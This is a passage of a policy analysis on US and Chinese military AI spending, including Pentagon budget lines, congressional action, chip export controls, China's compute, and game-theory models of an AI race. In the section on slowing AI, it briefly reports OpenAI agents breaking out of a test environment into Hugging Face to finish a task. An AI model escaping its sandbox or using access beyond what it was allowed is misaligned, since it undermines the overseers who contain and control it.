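The United States now relies mainly on a naval blockade. Iran is still attacking ships, and *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) describes reports that American forces have suffered more damage around the strait than Washington has disclosed. On 4 December Trump threatened to resume strikes without a lasting agreement. The next day Ratcliffe predicted that Iran's oil revenue would dry up by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue*. If Iran then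 gives in, Trump may get much of what he wanted, but through a blockade, a method that long predates AI.

Believers in AI superiority can fairly answer that targeting software did what it is supposed to do, which is hit targets. By early summer, only 13 Americans had died in the campaign against Iran, a country of about 90 million people. Believers can also argue, as they do about Afghanistan and Iraq, that the failure to change the government is little evidence of how well the weapons worked.

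That answer works for regime change but less well for the strait. Keeping a sea route open is an ordinary military task. The United States had sunk most of Iran's navy, controlled the air and had far better AI, but Iran could still threaten shipping with its remaining missiles, drones and small boats. An invasion fleet heading for Taiwan might be an easier target, but China would start that war with a much larger navy than Iran had, working air defences and AI only months behind that of the United States. The United States would start it with the missiles it has left after the Iran campaign.

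## What the United States spends on the belief

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in October. About 7% of that, or $102.5 billion, came under the heading "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) splits it into four lines:

| Line | Request | Reason the Pentagon gave |
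|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Lessons from recent conflicts |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46 billion | "Enduring strategic advantage" and more efficient buying |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Speeding up "disruptive capabilities" (the details are classified) |
| AI pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | Staying ahead of adversaries |

By 8 December Congress had approved none of it.

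### What the money was for

"Enduring strategic advantage" is close to the belief that the country with the best AI wins, but the Pentagon uses the phrase only for the computing line. Its next argument is about cost. Its offices have been buying AI chips in small, unconnected batches, which it calls "fiscally unsustainable". It wants one shared system, with computing centres at home and abroad, some next to regional military headquarters, and computers in containers for troops in the field. The government would own the system, though some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

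An official who expected AI to give only a useful edge could still want all of this, because soldiers can't use a model without computers to run it on. The total of $46 billion is large for a ministry but not for the AI industry. It would buy roughly one data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, which industry estimates say costs about $35 billion to $60 billion, chips included.

Less than a third of the money the Pentagon requested for drones would buy the drones themselves. It wanted $16.9 billion for uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, and $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites from enemy drones. Another $13.5 billion would pay for a supply network of leased sites and thousands of containers, and $4.3 billion for training and staff. Only $4.5 billion, or 8% of the request, would pay for the software that lets autonomous machines work together.

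That software and the three AI lines add up to $53.4 billion, so about half of the $102.5 billion was clearly for AI. Most of the rest would make sense even if people flew all the drones.

Hegseth's pace-setting projects, which he presented in January as the way to an "AI-first" force, got the smallest of the four budget lines. The money would pay to automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

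### From $225.9 million to $54.6 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme meant to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion for it in 2027, about 240 times as much.

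The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, with $1 billion in its regular budget and $53.6 billion in a one-off package. Some accounts give the total as $53.6 billion because the overview of that package leaves out the $1 billion.

The 240-fold jump exaggerates the change. The Pentagon describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, whereas the $225.9 million was for one year. The larger sum also covers guarding bases and moving supplies, well beyond the work of an office that tests drones. The regular budget request alone would have been a little over four times the 2026 figure, which is still a big increase for a programme that age.

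At an army conference in October, Hegseth said the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion in one-time funding for autonomous and robotic systems, and predicted "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones this year and millions later. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this request as separate from the $53.6 billion. But the Pentagon's overview also puts the $53.6 billion in the one-time package, so Hegseth was probably still asking for the same money.

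### A request that depended on one bill

All $102.5 billion was in the one-off $350 billion package, which the Pentagon calls "mandatory" spending. The term means only that the money comes from a separate law instead of the annual spending bills, and Congress still has to pass that law.

The administration wanted to pass the package through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes out of 100 that most bills need. A party uses it when it expects no help from the other side. Republicans had already passed two reconciliation bills since the start of 2025.

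Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that the Pentagon had put "a lot of high priority things" in the package. He said it would give the department more choice about when to spend the money and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. The placement shows that officials were willing to risk the AI funding, but not that they cared less about AI than they said, because the package also included missiles that the Pentagon clearly wants.

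The gamble went badly from early on:

- On 9 June two senior Republican senators who help write the spending bills, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted that the package would pass, as Insinna (2026), in *'Not an option'*, reported. Trump attacked McConnell and told Republicans to pass it immediately.
- In July House Republicans proposed a much smaller bill. It had $73 billion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together, less than the request for drones and AI alone. Sivak and Touchberry (2026), in *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*, found that senators who favour more defence spending thought it far too small.
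- On 18 November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

Rogers left open the possibility of a smaller bill, but only to fill "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created", which would mean paying for wars already fought. Santaliz reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026) that House Republicans wouldn't accept the larger bill without spending cuts elsewhere, and that the party had 16 session days left before Democrats took control in January. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, still called reconciliation an option.

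A request is weak evidence of spending and only slightly better evidence of belief. A president can easily request more than Congress will ever approve, either as an opening bid or to show voters and rivals what he cares about. The $350 billion package also offered money for AI, missiles, barracks and fighter aircraft all at once, so it reveals less about what officials believe than a budget that made them give up one for another.

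The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, came closest to naming such a sacrifice. He said in June that if the package failed, the department would ask how many "exquisite weapons", meaning the most expensive traditional ones, it was willing to give up for cheap autonomous ones. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) treated this as a warning to Congress. The remark may have been mainly a way to frighten members with shipyards and aircraft factories in their states. Michael was also defending large numbers of cheap machines, which shows more faith in numbers than in having the best AI.

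### What the Senate committee kept

In November the Senate's spending committee made its own choices. Its bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion for defence and intelligence, and moves nearly $69 billion of the one-off request into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows where much of that went:

| Item | In the one-off request | In the committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
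| Multi-year contracts for missiles and interceptors | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome, a planned national missile shield | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Drones and drone defence | $53.6 billion | About $5 billion |

The committee therefore saved more than 90% of the money for missile contracts but less than 10% of the money for drones. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones. If the $3 billion is in addition to the $1 billion in the Pentagon's regular request, DAWG would have $4 billion, about 18 times what it had in 2026 and 7% of what the Pentagon wanted.

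The committee can't have kept much of the $46 billion for AI computing either. Missile contracts, Golden Dome, DAWG and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter add up to almost $59 billion of the $69 billion, assuming that all the money for missile contracts came from the one-off request. That leaves about $10 billion, which would cover only about a fifth of the AI computing money even if the committee funded nothing else.

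These figures mostly reflect the committee's objections to how the Pentagon asked for the money, not a verdict on AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls paying for multi-year missile contracts with one-time money "at best, a contradiction in terms". It argues that companies won't build factories if the orders might stop after a year. It adds that the Pentagon had signed commitments for only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. Given that record, even a successful bill would have produced AI computing centres slowly.

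The committee also says that drones matter and complains that the Pentagon buys new technology too slowly. But it had a limited sum to add, and a year of fighting had used up missiles in numbers the country could count, so it put refilling the stocks first.

The White House had made a similar choice on 24 June, when it sent Congress an emergency request for $87.6 billion, less than three weeks after NSPM-11 ordered every national security agency to adopt AI faster. The request included $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for operations but, as Lackey points out, no dedicated money for the AI software that Trump's orders called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

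### Where the bills stood in early December

Two kinds of law govern American defence spending. An authorisation act sets policy and determines what the Pentagon may spend money on, and an appropriations act supplies the money. On 8 December both were unfinished.

The authorisation act was closer to passing. The House passed a version in July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published text it had negotiated since then. The House released its own text the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) puts the total at $1.141 trillion and says both versions emphasise aircraft and munitions. The Senate committee's June version would have created a command for robot warfare under a four-star general, according to Novelly's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). Such a command could, at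 little cost, change how the forces fight, which Andrew Marshall thought a revolution in military affairs required.

Money was further off, as neither chamber had finished the annual spending bills and government funding was due to run out on 11 December. House leaders wanted a stopgap, a law that keeps most agencies running at existing levels, until 19 March 2027. Rosenberg (2026), in *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*, reports that their bill left out defence policy and full-year defence funding, which Senate leaders hoped to pass in one large package. Rosenberg wrote a day earlier that Senate negotiators were trying to combine money for munitions with a ban on funding offensive action against Iran.

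Stopgap funding normally continues last year's spending and forbids new programmes. If DAWG continued at its 2026 rate until 19 March, it would receive about $105 million for the first five and a half months of the fiscal year, or 0.2% of the $54.6 billion reported in headlines.

### Private money

Private companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon has requested. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made a combined $400 billion or so in capital investments in 2025, mostly in data centres and their chips. That equals the Pentagon's $46 billion request about every six weeks, and the companies planned to spend considerably more in 2026.

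The comparison is rough because some of the companies' money goes on warehouses and offices, some of the data centres are abroad, and the Pentagon also buys AI through other accounts, including secret ones. None of this comes close to reversing the result.

American AI companies are building models for customers who want help writing code, searching the web and running a business, and they would want those customers even without a military rivalry with China. Whatever lead the United States has in AI models therefore owes little to officials' belief that AI superiority decides wars, and the models would improve almost as fast if the government abandoned that belief.

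Some private investment follows the belief. Investors have put large sums into companies that make military drones and software, and most of these companies need government contracts to repay their investors. Yet Lackey cites a finding that such companies still receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract spending, so the investors are relying on future contracts.

### Chips, permits and loans

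A government that wants to lead in AI can also hold back its rival or make it easier for its own companies to build. Neither takes much public money, so most of this effort doesn't show up in budgets.

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning three weeks earlier. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead, the old policy, was no longer enough in technologies as basic as advanced chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department said China could use the chips to improve its military planning, logistics and autonomous weapons.

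In January 2025, Biden's officials also wrote a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

Trump has repeatedly changed his policy on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to satisfy earlier export rules, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. By August Nvidia could sell the H20 again if it gave the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share. In 2026 the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of computing power in other countries and tried to stop them from distilling American models.

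Letting Nvidia sell good chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds is a strange policy if the best AI wins wars. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export bans push Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and help it improve, while sales keep them dependent on American technology. He could be right about the chip market, but the government would have to accept stronger Chinese AI now in return for influence later. Someone who expected AI to decide a war within a few years would probably reject that trade.

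At home, the Trump administration has mostly tried to remove obstacles to AI development. In July 2025 it published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, and on the same day Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres. That November he launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department is to link its supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. In his order, he compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the Genesis Mission covers energy and basic science as well as security, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single military purpose. An executive order also can't supply money that Congress hasn't approved.

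The White House added a technology strategy in August 2026. Tucker (2026) discusses it in *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military* as a way to deter China and encourage innovation. Most of these policies have both purposes.

Government loans could involve larger sums. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies that make critical technologies, and the April request included $20 billion for it. The office would set that money aside to cover possible losses on its loans, which would let it use up to $200 billion of lending authority that Congress approved in 2025. But the office exists to rebuild supply chains in general, and the request includes no figure for AI-related lending. The $20 billion was also in the package that Rogers declared dead.

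### What caused the spending

Commercial demand, lobbying, a wish to rebuild American industry, and the belief that AI wins wars could each explain these policies. These explanations overlap, and a politician influenced by all four doesn't have to say which one mattered. Knowing when each policy was adopted and what was given up for it helps to separate them.

The chip controls are the best evidence that the government holds this belief. Biden's officials announced them almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they weren't reacting to the commercial boom that followed. Their reasons were largely military. The controls also cost American companies billions in sales, and the chip industry lobbied to loosen them. The government probably wouldn't have imposed them unless it thought a lead in AI mattered a great deal for security. But a government would also want to keep a rival from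 getting technology that was very useful to its army but wouldn't decide a war.

Trump's decision to allow chip sales is evidence against the belief's influence on policy. In 2025 the military argument was at least as popular in Washington as in 2022, and AI was much more capable, but Trump still put commerce first. Believers can say that he made a mistake, or that Huang persuaded him with a bad argument, but in either case the belief wasn't strong enough to control policy when a large company had a lot to lose.

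Companies were already building data centres as fast as they could get electricity when Trump ordered faster permitting. *Winning the Race* calls technological dominance a national security imperative, but it also promises an industrial revolution and a renaissance. A government that cared only about growth would probably have issued much the same order.

The drone request has a different history. The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023, when both armies in Ukraine were already using small drones in large numbers, and its 2027 request cites lessons from recent conflicts. Even if officials stopped believing that the best AI wins wars, they would still want most of these drones, and they would certainly still want defenses against enemy drones.

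Industrial policy explains more of the $350 billion than AI does. The largest heading was $113.1 billion for the defence industrial base. That included $48.7 billion for critical minerals, slightly more than the amount for AI computing. The Pentagon says this money supports Trump's "once-in-a-century revival of American industry". Some of the minerals go into chips and drones, but the country would need them for ordinary missiles too.

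Lobbying is harder to characterize because the companies want different things. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, while Anthropic argued for tighter controls. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the race with China would be effectively over if American companies couldn't train their models on copyrighted work. Lackey's company wants a budget line for software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Lackey's company each pointed to a rival to argue for something that would help their business. Nvidia also cited China, but drew the opposite conclusion. The belief gives lobbyists arguments that officials respond to. Lobbyists don't necessarily get what they ask for, though, and Lackey hadn't got his budget line when he wrote.

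That leaves the $46 billion for AI computing, the closest thing in the budget to a purchase of AI superiority. The request came three months after Hegseth's January memo, and its stated reason fits the memo. But a department usually starts work on its budget more than a year ahead, so the two probably came from the same planning, rather than one causing the other. The efficiency argument alone might have justified a smaller request, and the belief probably made the actual request larger and more hurried.

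On a generous count, then, belief in AI superiority could account for about half of the $102.5 billion, but for very little spending that Congress had approved by early December. The belief has had a much larger effect on what American companies may sell to China.

Michael's threat is a better test of the belief than anything in the 2027 request. The Pentagon normally sends Congress its next budget request early in the year. If the fiscal 2028 request moves the AI computing money into the regular budget and cuts ships or crewed aircraft to make room, officials will have given up something they value for AI. They could instead ask for another one-off package and avoid the choice again.

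## How rivals respond, and whether belief feeds a race

American officials defend their AI spending by pointing to China. If Chinese officials defend theirs by pointing to the United States, each government's spending gives the other a reason to spend more. The belief that AI superiority decides wars could then lead both governments to spend heavily, even if it is false.

### What China spends

China publishes no total for military AI. The large figures in the news all cover something else:

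| Amount | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | A national AI investment fund | Official size, but few of its investments are public |
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years | State-run data centres | A draft described by unnamed sources |
| 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) by 2030 | All information infrastructure | A published plan with no separate figure for AI |
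| 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion) in 2026 | The whole official defence budget | Official but incomplete, with no line for AI |

By October 2026 the national fund had disclosed three direct investments, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek at a valuation of 350 billion yuan, for a stake of less than 0.3%, 1.4 billion yuan into the video generator Kling, and an undisclosed sum into Moonshot. The ministry official who described the fund talked about the size of China's AI industry and how many manufacturers use AI. Small stakes in chatbots and video software don't look like preparation for war, although the same models could later serve the army.

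Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) links the data centre plan to Beijing's ambition to surpass the United States. The Standard adds that officials were still in early discussions in June and wanted local suppliers to provide at least 80% of the technology. The plan leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Over five years, $295 billion is $59 billion a year, or about 8% of the $725 billion that Capacity says American companies have set aside for AI in 2026. The 3.8 trillion yuan in eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) may include some of the same data centres, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

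Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related purchasing requests that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large share of them. Most of those they studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None of these was for a major weapon. Many were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One was for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. The army also hopes that AI advice will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

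These were public requests, many aimed at companies that had never worked with the army, so the most sensitive and expensive projects are probably missing. The records are good evidence of the army's interests but not of its total spending. A related study by CSET found 2,857 AI contracts spread over 1,560 organisations, of which 1,222 won only one.

### China's computing power

Outsiders can use satellite pictures to help estimate a data centre's computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, did this for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on each building, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and from that how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

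They estimated that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. Allowing only for the uncertainty about Horinger, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%, so Horinger is much smaller even at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion. The entire national AI fund would pay for less than one and a half such sites.

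China as a whole also has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of what China had by the end of 2025, though that estimate is very rough. Huawei will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026) reports that the timing depends on how many Huawei can make, and that DeepSeek wants them for answering users, not for training models.

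A government that can't get enough chips will spend less on AI than it would like. China's lower spending is therefore weak evidence that its leaders doubt the value of AI superiority.

### Smaller budgets elsewhere

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Few leaders have stated the belief so plainly, yet Russia has spent less on AI than most large countries. Its federal AI project for 2021 to 2024 had a budget of around 30 billion roubles, or about $400 million. Secret military programmes would add to that, but the war in Ukraine has mostly led Russia to buy shells, missiles and cheap drones.

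Britain promised in 2025 to spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" that connects sensors to weapons, and ministers justified it with lessons from Ukraine. France set up a military AI agency in 2024 with a planned budget of about €300 million a year, partly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. In 2024 India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for civilian AI, mainly for shared computing, start-ups and training, while its military AI agency was to get only about $12 million a year. These government commitments are fairly firm, though governments don't always spend what they commit. The European Union's €200 billion AI plan of 2025 is much less certain, because private investors pledged €150 billion of it.

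None of these countries is spending as if it expected to have the best AI. They seem to want a useful edge, a domestic industry or some independence from the United States and China.

### A game for two states

A simple game shows how the belief could push two states into a race. Each state chooses to race for better AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, because they save money and avoid some danger. If both race, each gets 2. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

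Suppose AI offers only a useful edge, so that a state racing alone gets 2.5. If it expects its rival to hold back, it should hold back too, because mutual restraint gives it 3. If it expects its rival to race, it should race, because it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint can last, but it requires a lot of trust. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above 80%. At exactly 80%, it would expect 2.4 points either way.

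Now suppose AI superiority is decisive and a lone racer gets 5. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. A state that races gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña. Trust can't solve it, because even a state that was certain its rival would hold back would gain 2 points by racing.

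This can happen even if a government isn't sure that AI is decisive. If it thinks racing alone might be worth 5 and would otherwise be worth 2.5, it should break mutual restraint once it puts the chance of the higher payoff above 20%. The person in the earlier example who put the chance of a decisive advantage at 24% would race.

But the game has a weakness that favours the believers. A country that holds back alone gets 0 even when AI offers only a useful edge, though coming second should hurt much less in that case. If that country got 2.2 instead, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. A government that thinks AI offers only a useful edge, as better radios do, can therefore let its rival overspend.

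### Richardson's arms race

The game has a single move, whereas real states adjust their spending every year. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, described that process with a pair of equations in the 1930s. In his model a state builds arms in reaction to its rival's arms and cuts them because they are a burden. It also has a fixed grievance that would make it arm even if the rival had nothing:

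yearly change in arms = reaction × rival's arms − restraint × own arms + grievance

Two identical states stop adding arms when each one's level of arms equals grievance ÷ (restraint − reaction). If grievance is 10, restraint is 1 and reaction is 0.5, that level is 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20. If reaction rises to 0.8, the level rises to 10 ÷ 0.2, or 50.

The increase is so large because each reaction causes another. Grievance alone would lead each state to hold 10 units of arms. With a reaction of 0.5, each adds 5 in response to the other's 10, then 2.5 in response to that 5, and so on toward a total of 20. With a reaction of 0.8, the additions are 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and they shrink so slowly that the total approaches 50. With a reaction of 1 or more, the additions never shrink, so arms grow without limit.

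A belief that small leads decide wars would make a state react more strongly to its rival, because each step the rival takes looks more dangerous. The belief can also lead a state that doesn't share it to spend more. If only one state's reaction rises to 0.8, that state ends up with 30 units, and its rival goes from 20 to 25.

The same level of arms can also have a different cause. If the reaction stays at 0.5 and the grievance rises from 10 to 25, the two states again reach 50. In Richardson's equations the grievance covers everything that doesn't depend on the rival's arms, so it could include a wish to help domestic industry. Rising budgets in both countries therefore don't prove that the governments are reacting to each other. Researchers who later fitted such equations to American and Soviet budgets often found that a country's own spending in the previous year predicted its budget better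 than its rival's spending did.

### Races in which everyone can lose

Neither model includes the danger that hurried AI development could harm both countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), focuses on that danger. In its model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of AGI. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either has accelerated, both also lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse or war.

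Two careful countries have equal chances of being first. If one accelerates, the careful one's chance falls to x. Against a careful rival, accelerating is worthwhile when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose AGI is worth 100 points to the first country and 20 to the second, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 80, or 24 points. Both countries will accelerate if the shared loss from doing so is 10 points, but both can stay careful if it is 40. If their leaders come to believe that being first is worth 200, accelerating gains them 54 points, which is enough to outweigh a loss of 40.

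In this model, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to, even when the danger is large enough for restraint to work. That result assumes that two countries racing are no more dangerous than one, an assumption Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing. If the second racer added another 40 points of harm, the careful country would do better to stay careful, because it would give up 24 points to avoid losing 40. Whether it makes sense for a country to slow down alone therefore depends on how much danger each racer adds, which nobody has measured.

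Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. In the example with a cost of 10, a country that accelerates gains 14 points if AGI arrives that round. If the chance of this is 10%, restraint can last if careful development earns about 1.6 points more per round than accelerating, perhaps because careful products fail less often. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn 14 points more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI and its dangers seem closer.

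RAND's next game theory study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), has more pessimistic results. It starts with a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone. Repeated play can help in the earlier study but worsens the rivalry in this one, so neither result is a good basis for policy without evidence about which assumptions are right.

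In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman instead asked how careful the winner of a race would be. In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. Teams also have a level of enmity, from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

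If two teams know each other's skill, the most care the leader can take without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity. If it took more, its rival would find it worthwhile to take less care and win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes 0.3 of full care, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it can take 0.6 of full care, and the chance falls to 40%.

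A country that expects to be conquered if it comes second has an enmity close to 1, so in this model too, belief in a decisive edge makes the race more dangerous. But believers can also use the model to argue for export controls, because a larger lead lets the leader take more care, provided that it spends the extra lead on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take bigger risks when they know more about each other's skill, so publishing every benchmark score might not calm a race. Abraham and colleagues do, however, consider it essential to know that a rival has kept a promise to be careful.

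### Do the two countries react to each other?

The clearest reaction is in chips. After the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, China put far more public money into making its own. In May 2024 it set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan, more than five times the size of its AI fund. The proposed 80% rule for data centres serves the same purpose. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but the American controls made the need much more urgent.

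The army's requests are also a response to the United States, though mostly to its ships and satellites. China would want to find American submarines even if the United States had no AI. American analysts then treat the requests as a reason to move faster. Probasco and colleagues conclude that Washington should respond to China's quick prototyping by reforming its purchasing and experimenting faster, though they also recommend talks. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses later requests, including one for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, to argue for limits on chip sales. This is what we would expect to see in Richardson's loop, with each side's reports citing the other's precautions.

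China's budget totals fit the theory less well. Its official defence budget grew by 7% in 2026, the eleventh straight year of single-digit growth and the smallest rise since 2021, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. A government panicking about American AI would probably spend less evenly. But the official budget leaves out some military spending, and CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* notes that China reports less openly than many countries. The government could also be moving money towards AI within a steadily growing budget.

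Some Chinese spending decisions came too early to be responses to American plans. China set up its national AI fund in January 2025, days before Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for American data centres, so the fund can't have been a response to it. China also announced its 2026 defence budget a month before the Pentagon asked for $102.5 billion for drones and AI. China's next defence budget, due in March 2027, will be the first that could be a response to that request. If it rises by another 7%, Chinese leaders either weren't alarmed by the request or didn't expect Congress to approve it.

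In the United States, most AI investment is private and follows commercial demand. The two governments clearly react to each other over chips and the design of military systems, but commercial and industrial aims explain most of the investment on both sides.

### "What about China?"

In 2026 the belief became part of a dispute over whether American companies should slow AI development. By August more than 1,300 AI workers had called for slower development. According to ChinaTechNews, others, including people in the Trump administration, responded by asking "What about China?" because they feared losing a lead of about six months. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea.

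The Pentagon has refused to slow down on AI, arguing that a slower pace would give American adversaries an opening, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. Trump agrees and says that AI will stay under human control. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said that staying ahead in AI is probably one of the country's most important tasks, for both military and economic reasons, and called it a race the country can't lose.

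The Pentagon's position has considerable merit. Nobody can yet check whether Chinese laboratories have slowed down, and an American pause could give them time to catch up. Nor would an American slowdown remove the Chinese open-weight models that companies around the world can already download and adapt. A lead may also help diplomacy. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, told the reporters that China won't engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but seems more interested in talking about AI, because it sees a gap that may favour the United States.

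Those who want to slow AI development think a lead is worth little to a country that can't control its own AI. In July OpenAI's software agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to complete a task they had been given. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that AI could go out of control at the Pentagon, as it could anywhere else. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too, though not by the same amount.

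The risk of a delay depends largely on its length. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If such a wait delayed everything by the full 60 to 90 days, it would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead. Two 90-day waits would use up all of it if China didn't slow down at all. A country could accept one such wait fairly easily if a six-month lead is only a useful edge, but even one is a serious risk if a lead of a few months decides wars.

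"What about China?" is a sensible question on either view. In the game where a lone racer gets 2.5, it is a reason to find out what China would do and to look for ways to check. In the game where a lone racer gets 5, racing is better whatever China does, so the answer makes no difference. People who ask the question to end the discussion are assuming the second game, usually without giving evidence for it.

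Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, defends speed on other grounds. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments can only guess what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety, and that the damage will grow as AI becomes more capable. Kreps and colleagues leave the disagreement open. Brundage has the stronger argument for now, because Kreps's depends on openness, and a race for a decisive advantage gives both sides strong reasons to hide what they have.

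### Talks between Washington and Beijing

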